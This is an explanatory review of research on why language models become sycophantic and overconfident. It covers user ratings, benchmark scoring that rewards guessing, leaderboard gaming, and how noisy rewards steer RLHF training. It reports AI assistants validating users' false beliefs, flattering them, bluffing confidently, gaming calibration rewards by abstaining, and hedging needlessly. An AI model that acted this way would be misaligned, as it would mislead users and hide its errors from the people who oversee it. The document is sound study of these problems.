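People liked the objective version least. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It also scored well below the default version on satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). After adjustment for other differences, it trailed the default by about 0.8 points on respect, 0.6 on satisfaction and 0.5 on trust.

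The objective version may also have made people less comfortable with their own views. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with it and in 4% of those with the default, although the overall test for differences between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with each version.

The other three versions received similar ratings, although their accuracy under pushback ranged from 59.6% down to 8.7%. Extra flattery didn't raise approval, possibly because the default was already agreeable enough. In tests where a neutral assistant would side with the user half the time, the default did so 72% to 80% of the time.

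A second group of 198 people used the four versions to improve emails to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version the writer had used. The emails improved by 0.30 points on average, and the four groups' final drafts didn't differ detectably.

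The study could have missed a meaningful benefit from the more accurate assistant. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the default ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points, and 0.18 points would be more than half of the average improvement. Writing a complaint about headphones is also an easy task that leaves little room for factual errors, and all four versions had the same extra instructions about what kind of feedback to give.

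The larger limitation is that Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The accuracy figures come from trivia with a simulated user, the ratings come from policy discussions that have no right answer, and the people who wrote emails didn't rate the assistant. J can't be calculated from these results, and they don't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. A user who saw the strongly sycophantic version abandon a correct answer might have given it a much lower rating.

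The experiment also doesn't separate disagreement from tone. The instructions for the objective version also told it to be direct and brief and to skip unnecessary praise, while both sycophantic versions had to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement. Testing a version that was warm but kept its position would help settle this. If people liked it as much as the default, a company could raise accuracy under pushback without losing approval.

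A similar preference appeared in more personal conversations. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in October 2026, in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental engagement.

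Lee reports that the default chatbot had much the same effect on enjoyment and engagement as the validating one. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that people rated the default and sycophantic versions alike.

Hall and Hart's experiment shows that which chatbot rates better depends on what a company asks its users. "Would you use this again?" would favour the validating chatbot, while "Did you learn anything?" would favour the challenging one. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify either question, but it seems more likely to capture enjoyment. The results don't show that the challenging chatbot gave better advice, since relationship problems have no answer key. Longer replies might also come from people defending themselves.

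### Ratings in real use

Participants in experiments know they are being studied and usually have little at stake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ratings from people using Anthropic's assistant Claude for their own purposes. The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs or that the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common kind of severe case, which concerns false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

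Sharma and colleagues studied approval using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier flagged those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Flagged interactions of all three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated interaction. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't simply reflect the topics people were discussing.

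The conversations about beliefs are the closest to a test of correctness. In these, the assistant rarely invented falsehoods outright and far more often validated what the user already thought, for example by confirming that someone was persecuting them. This resembles the earlier example of a user who praises every answer that matches their belief, where J is −1 on the questions the user is mistaken about.

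Some users went further and showed signs of having adopted a false belief, with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". These conversations also had an above-average share of thumbs-up. The share was much lower than average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't really theirs. Some of these users regretted having sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and "it wasn't me" was one of the recurring phrases.

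A plausible explanation is that approval follows quality more closely once people have seen the consequences. Someone who sends a bad message may get an angry reply within the hour, but people may never find out that a belief they hold is false. Whether the manager learns that the growth figure is wrong may depend on whether anyone at the presentation knows the heat-pump market.

However, the way the classifier works may produce part of this pattern. It detects an adopted belief from signs that the user accepted the assistant's answer, and people who accept an answer are more likely to be pleased with it. It often detects a regretted action from the user's complaint, and people who complain are more likely to click thumbs-down. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The ratings are therefore good evidence that a thumbs-up doesn't rule out this kind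 of error, but weaker evidence that users prefer replies that contain it.

A reward model's choices don't necessarily match users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so the model neither favored disempowering answers, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

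### Are complaints more informative than praise?

In the medical experiment, with a model that was accurate 56% of the time, an answer that people accepted had a 58% chance of being accurate, and an answer they rejected had a 33% chance. Rejection is therefore a useful warning, but acceptance is almost no evidence of accuracy.

This follows from how rarely people rejected anything. Just as praise multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two approval rates, withholding praise multiplies them by this ratio:

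(share of right answers not approved) / (share of wrong answers not approved).

The medical participants can be compared with an imaginary group that praises rarely but has the same J.

| | Approve 95% of right and 87% of wrong answers | Approve 13% of right and 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Effect of approval on the odds of being right | × 1.09 | × 2.6 |
| Effect of no approval on the odds of being right | × 0.38 | × 0.92 |

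When J is above zero, the rarer reaction carries more information. Complaints should therefore be more informative where people approve of almost everything, and praise should be more informative where it is rare, as hearts are on Meta's chatbot. But the medical participants had to answer yes or no, whereas most people using a real product click nothing. They could do so for any reason, so a lack of praise can't be treated as a complaint.

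Another advantage of complaints is that users often explain what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this helps. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant a single fault in each answer. It might swap cause and effect, delete a crucial detail, replace one name or number with another, or reverse a logical condition. It also wrote short complaints in the style of a casual user. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a complaint.

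| What the complaint contained | Faults fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Faults fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from smaller samples, so they are less precise. Still, being told only "wrong" seems to have helped a little, and details helped more. Qwen3-8B benefited most because it found fewer of the faults by itself.

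The gap was sometimes larger in a wider set of requests that included creative writing. For example, when the fault was a swapped cause and effect, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 98.0% of these faults with a full complaint and 77.4% without one. This comparison is less trustworthy because people who checked a sample of the creative-writing answers found that about 41% of the planted changes hadn't made the answer invalid.

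Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. This is weaker evidence about correctness, because a model that has read a complaint is bound to address it better, whether or not the user was right. The automated judgements of whether an answer had resolved a real complaint also agreed poorly with human ones.

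Developers use language models as a cheap substitute for human approval. One such judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the sound answer at least 96% of the time when a planted fault was the only difference between two answers. It did much worse on revised answers that also differed in other ways. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the fault only with the help of a complaint, the judge preferred the fixed version 55% of the time. For real complaints, the figure was 34%.

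The revisions made without a complaint had more style changes and fewer content changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was rewarding polish. They think this explains why Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model to compare results, found user feedback of little use for improving answers. Human judges might not do much better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revised answers, but this was very difficult because the answers were so long and covered so many subjects.

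These findings don't compare complaints with praise directly, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise from their data. They also planted the faults that the artificial complaints described, so every one of those complaints was justified. The experiment shows how useful justified complaints are, but not how often real complaints are justified. When they had a model sort real complaints, it classed only 48% as useful to other people asking the same question. The rest reflected personal taste or circumstances. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan.

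Users will also complain about some correct answers. A user who clicks thumbs-down because an assistant disagreed with them may be penalizing a correct answer. The people in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave their lowest ratings to the version that was best at sticking to correct answers.

In Tran's trivia experiment, when the user called an answer wrong without offering another, the model corrected 15% of its wrong answers and abandoned 60% of its right ones. A bare complaint would therefore raise that model's accuracy only if more than 80% of the answers people complained about were wrong. In the medical experiment, about 67% of the rejected answers would be the less accurate ones. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and questions, but it suggests that a complaint can be a better guide to correctness than praise and still make the next answer worse.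 A complaint that says what is wrong is less likely to do this, because the assistant can check the specific claim.

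## Why are fluent, confident answers rewarded over accurate ones?

People often reward fluent, confident answers over accurate ones because they can see fluency and confidence at a glance, while checking accuracy takes time and knowledge. Developers have reasons to favor such answers too. Most of the best-known tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it guesses. Companies also compete for votes and returning users, and both depend partly on style.

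The manager with the heat-pump report could see in seconds that it was well organised. To check the growth figure, they would have had to find a reliable source, make sure it covered the same country and years, and compare the numbers. Many times a day, someone paid to rate answers faces the same choice between judging how an answer reads and checking whether it is correct.

### What raters notice

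Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much accuracy counts in people's ratings of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition or a false statement, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misreadings of the source text lowered it much less.

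Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), probably because false statements take more work to spot.

Raters' first impressions of an answer seem to affect how they judge its facts. In some trials, the researchers showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request, and asked them to judge the facts regardless of the request. The raters correctly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. A good first impression may have the opposite effect and make people trust the facts too easily.

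In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

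Answers that people found more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better answers may simply sound more assertive. Answers written under cautious instructions got the lowest ratings, probably in part because those instructions raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The result about missed errors is more convincing because the researchers excluded refusals from it. Its main weakness is that they supplied the "expert" judgements themselves.

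In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how judges weigh accuracy against length and grammar. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length and the planted mistakes. Some mistakes were obvious, such as advice to deal with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and two language models. They compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. An answer rated 100 points above another should score about 64% against it, counting a tie as half a win.

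| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors above short answers with none. On their ratings, the long, wrong answer would score about 58% against the short, correct one, compared with about 31% on the experts' ratings. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings for major errors, but it rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short, correct one, and it lowered its ratings more for bad grammar than for major factual errors.

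A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, since a 100-word answer can contain more useful advice than a 50-word one. The experts' ratings are also rough, because they judged only 200 pairs. But length can't explain why the crowdworkers barely distinguished between a correct long answer and a long one full of major errors. Asking them about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language didn't help much. If they had noticed the errors but cared more about other things, their answers about accuracy should have reflected the errors, so most of them probably hadn't checked.

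Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States estimated the probability that a model's answers to exam or trivia questions were right. Most lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions themselves, so they had to rely heavily on the explanation.

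The researchers scored these estimates by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the internal probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

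Another set of participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Each increase in length made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

All three studies used models that are now obsolete, and a current assistant is unlikely to make an error as obvious as recommending ten cups of coffee. Its errors are usually harder to find, so people probably have more reason to rely on how an answer sounds.

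Developers now use AI judges for much of their rating. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) finds that these judges score the same research idea differently depending on the style in which it is written. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that AI judges favour longer answers even when they contain errors, and sometimes mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Replacing human raters with models therefore doesn't remove the problem, although GPT-4 noticed major errors better than the crowdworkers did in Wu and Aji's experiment.

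### Why guessing pays on tests

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests with an answer key reward confident guessing, even though the grader knows which answers are right.

A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they think the usual way of scoring tests discourages this.

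On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

so the model should abstain. In general, if the chance of being right is p and an error costs L points, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

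p > L / (1 + L).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only if the chance exceeds | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Deducting points for wrong answers is a much older idea than language models. The American SAT used to do it, and some Indian entrance exams have too.

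The same reasoning applies to approval. If people approve of right answers at one rate and wrong answers at another, the expected approval for a guess is

p × (approval rate for right answers) + (1 − p) × (approval rate for wrong answers).

At the medical experiment's acceptance rates of 95% for right answers and 87% for wrong ones, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would be accepted 89% of the time (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.87). "I don't know" would have to please 89% of people to do as well. The experiment didn't measure reactions to "I don't know", but Hosking and colleagues' raters marked refusals down more than any other fault. Approval from people who can't check answers may therefore encourage guessing even more than an ordinary exam does, because an exam gives no points for a wrong answer.

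### Do real tests favour guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But its instructions allow a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors and a 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user solve the problem, so an honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than an answer with errors.

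Two OpenAI models show the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly every question and GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. The figures come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, except for the last column, which is the share right minus the share wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 1 |
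|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini did better than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini. Much of o4-mini's advantage on the ordinary test had come from guessing more often.

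Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four stronger models. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined to answer.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Score if errors cost 1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
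| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models but raised their scores when errors were penalized. A developer who wanted to report high accuracy would have had a reason to leave the check out.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the penalty stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. (When there was no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the check, all four models scored below zero when each error lost them 3 or 9 points. They would have scored higher by refusing every question, so they were still guessing too often even though the prompt stated the penalty.

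### Objections to the scoring argument

These experiments show that common tests favour guessing, but they don't show that models guess because of the tests. Developers also use private tests and human judgements, and they don't have to maximise a public accuracy score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though guessing less often lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Test scores are probably one of several influences, and the experiments don't measure how large that influence is.

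Better models have fewer occasions to guess. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had less to gain from the consistency check than GPT-5 did, probably because it knew more of the answers. But more knowledge and web search won't eliminate the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research, explains that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size or search tools.

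No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, so a test that states the penalty is less realistic than one where the model must infer the stakes. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess when a user who states no penalty asks for a lift's weight limit.

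Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out most of the ways people express doubt. An assistant might say "I would guess 2019", or give the decade but not the year. The heat-pump report could have included the growth figure with a note that it came from a single uncertain source. The simple scoring rule would mark that figure wrong, although the note would have given the manager a reason to check it.

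Finally, a model can exploit a rule that rewards caution. If models lose a point for each error and nothing for abstaining, a model that refuses every question scores zero, which may be higher than most of its competitors' scores. A model can similarly exploit rules that reward accurate statements of confidence by giving a useless answer and correctly reporting that it has almost no confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some models trained on such rules did roughly this, often by abstaining, and became less accurate, although other versions of the rules avoided the problem.

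### How far tests penalised errors by 2026

Some newer tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong.

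Only three of the 36 models first tested scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which puts its score at roughly −10. Ranking by accuracy alone would have placed GPT-5 above Claude 4.1 Opus.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth, but no real model came close to refusing them all. The most cautious one attempted 42% and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

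Other researchers have chosen higher penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts four points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least 80%. The products get no information about the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how they behave as sold.

Incentives depend more on whether penalties for wrong answers count toward the headline scores that developers advertise. The company Artificial Analysis, which runs AA-Omniscience, combines it with other tests in a widely quoted ranking called the Intelligence Index. As of November 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counted for 10% of the total and avoiding wrong answers for another 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*.

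Even a 5% weight for avoiding errors can make guessing on that test lower a model's score. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right. Suppose the index still uses that definition, and a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%, so it earns 4 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding errors. If it then guesses on ten of the questions it had declined and gets three right, it earns 4.3 points for accuracy but only about 1.75 for avoiding errors. Its total falls from 6.5 to about 6.05. Guessing would raise this model's total only if roughly 60% or more of the guesses were right.

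Artificial Analysis' index, a prominent ranking, now discourages wild guesses on factual questions, but the part that does so has a 5% weight. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, three-quarters of the index comes from office work, coding and science, which have their own scoring rules. That 5% part would not discourage a model from bluffing on those tasks.

### Votes and returning users

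Public voting gives developers another reason to please users. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. A high rank is good publicity, so developers benefit from learning what voters like.

Wu and Aji's crowdworkers rated correct 100-word answers 121 points above correct 50-word answers, but only 66 points above long answers with several major errors. Experts showed the opposite preference, with gaps of 133 and 270 points. If voters behaved like the crowdworkers, a developer competing for their votes would gain more from making short answers longer than from making long ones correct.

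Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. They may judge better than crowdworkers because they choose the subject and often know something about it, but they also have opinions about it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answers.

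The site's operators have tried to separate style from substance. In August 2024 they introduced "style control", which adds the difference in style between two answers to the formula that predicts the vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + s × (style of A − style of B))).

Here r is a model's adjusted rating, and s measures how much voters favour a feature such as length, headings, lists or bold type. Fitting both at once estimates how models would rank if their answers looked alike. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the operators published a similar adjustment for sentiment and made style control the default.

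This reduces the advantage of padding, but a model still doesn't lose votes for an invented figure if voters can't tell it's wrong. The adjustment also covers only features that someone has thought to measure, and it may penalize answers that are long for a good reason.

Developers can also submit a version of a model built to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by Cohere Labs, examines how companies might exploit the site's lack of transparency to raise their scores. The site's operators have responded to the study.

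Companies also want people to come back. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's chatbot predict whether users return, which gives companies a reason to seek more hearts. Before releasing a new version, a company may run an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others keep the old one. Lambert describes OpenAI as using these tests to measure engagement time and thumbs ratings, alongside tests of ability and safety.

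Lambert doubts that developers set out to maximise engagement. People who train models' behaviour at several companies told him that user retention wasn't "remotely on their radar" and that they were more concerned with problems such as which sensitive requests a model should accept. Longer conversations also cost a company money. But Lambert thinks heavy use of ChatGPT is OpenAI's biggest advantage, one it has to protect as other chatbots compete for users' time.

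Lambert's account is second-hand and dates from May 2025, but even if it is right, it doesn't rule out pressure to please users. Suppose a team trains ten versions without trying to improve retention, then releases the one with the best A/B results. If flattery helps a version in those tests, the team will tend to release a more flattering one, even if nobody intended to. The strength of this effect depends on how much weight the team gives to its other tests, and companies rarely disclose that weight.

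### When confidence is deserved

Confidence is useful when it matches the chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues had people rate versions of each model's explanations that sounded unsure, fairly sure or sure. They kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that sounds sure only when it has good reason to be. In these ratings, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations.

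An assistant that hedged every answer would lose this benefit, because its doubt would be as uninformative as constant confidence. However, knowing which answers were doubtful didn't help the participants answer more exam questions correctly, because they weren't experts and had no better answer to switch to. The manager in the heat-pump example would be better off, because after a warning about the growth figure they would know which number to look up.

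Style can be a fair clue to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex, technical language, although the crowdworkers didn't notice the difference. A rater who preferred those answers because they sounded expert would sometimes have chosen the more accurate one, but for a poor reason. That preference becomes dangerous when training or clever instructions produce the style without the accuracy that used to accompany it.

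Needless hedging is also a fault, since a user gains nothing from "I don't know" when the assistant could have answered. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, looks for this by asking the same question several times. If a model sometimes declines but is usually right when it answers, its caution was probably unnecessary. The paper also found many wrong answers in which the model's confidence was above 80%, so a model can be too cautious on some questions and too confident on others.

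When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, while its wrong answers rose by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of the model's caution on this test was justified. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, though, and the result may not hold for everyday questions. Researchers are training models to answer only above a confidence level that the user sets, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

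Competition might eventually hurt assistants that mislead people, but only if users keep noticing errors and leave. Where users notice as few errors as people did in the medical experiment, an assistant that made half as many errors as its competitors would gain little advantage.

But the people in that experiment judged each answer right after reading it. Many users find out later whether an answer was right, for instance when a program crashes or a client disputes a figure, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude suggest that people who regret acting on an answer rate it lower. Companies that buy assistants for their staff can also measure the finished work and switch suppliers. The threat of losing users should therefore encourage accuracy most in fields such as programming, where users often discover errors, and least for advice that nobody checks.

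## What does a model learn from praise that says nothing about correctness?

Praise that goes equally often to right and wrong answers can't teach a model which answers are right, but it can change how the model answers. If people praise confident answers, training makes the model sound confident more often. Its accuracy then rises or falls depending on how often its confident answers were already right. If people praise at random, training should change nothing on average, but in some experiments random rewards have raised scores on a mathematics test by more than 20 percentage points.

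Most of these experiments use mathematics or code, because a program can check the answers and researchers can choose exactly how often the reward is wrong. They are better evidence of how faulty rewards work than of how much harm faulty praise does to a deployed assistant.

### How J becomes a learning signal

Suppose a thumbs-up gives an answer a reward of 1 and no thumbs-up gives it 0. Let w be the approval rate for wrong answers, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

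expected reward = w + J × c.

The average reward is w for a wrong answer and w + J, the approval rate for right answers, for a right one. For the user who praises 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, w is 0.5 and J is 0.3.

The constant w has no effect on what the model learns, as Gupta and Joshi explain. In a popular training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. If a share q of the answers is right, the group's average is about w + Jq, which leaves

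right answer: (w + J) − (w + Jq) = J(1 − q)

wrong answer: w − (w + Jq) = −Jq.

The difference between the two is J, no matter how generous the user is with praise overall. The signals below are for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Approval of right and wrong answers | J | Average reward | Signal for a right answer | Signal for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 0.3 | 0.68 | +0.12 | −0.18 |
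| 80% and 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 80% | −0.3 | 0.62 | −0.12 | +0.18 |

Training therefore teaches the model to be correct when J is above zero, to be wrong when J is below zero, and neither when J is zero. This holds as long as the user's mistakes are random, not systematic.

GRPO also divides each result by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad and colleagues use this to derive how p, the share of wrong answers, changes during training. In the simplest case,

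rate of change of p = −k × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where k is a positive constant set by the size of the training steps. The sign of J determines the direction of learning, and a small J makes it slow. Learning also stalls when p is close to 0 or 1. If a model never answers a question correctly, there is no right answer for training to reinforce, even with a perfect reward.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with a set of tests, then corrupted the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

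| Right programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results follow the order of J. A reward that favoured wrong programs by only ten percentage points destroyed almost all of the model's ability, because training kept moving the model in the same direction for 1,410 steps. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that a model learns a little less from generous rewards than from sparing ones. That is discouraging for the use of human approval as a reward, since people who can't check an answer tend to accept nearly everything.

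According to the equation, any J above zero should eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect reward, and a J of 0.5 should only make training take about twice as long. The experiment ended too early to confirm this. The prediction also assumes no penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the researchers had switched that penalty off. With the penalty, their equations predict that the model will settle at fewer errors than the base policy if J is above zero, more if J is below zero, and the same number if J is zero. RLHF normally includes this penalty, so weakly informative praise should produce a small lasting improvement rather than slow progress toward perfect accuracy.

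J doesn't always predict the outcome, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of the rewards flipped, compared with 76% when none were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should have just slowed its learning.

### Praise for a trait other than correctness

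People's mistakes are often not random, as when a user praises every confident answer. To see what training does then, one has to follow different kinds of answer separately. Shapira and colleagues do this for an ideal version of RLHF, in which training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the base policy. The solution is

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z.

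Here β is the optimisation pressure. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward), a weight that is larger for answers with a higher reward. It then divides by Z, the average weight under the base policy, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their Theorem 1 gives the effect on any trait an answer can have, such as confidence, length or agreement with the user:

change in the trait = covariance(trait, e^(β × reward)) / Z.

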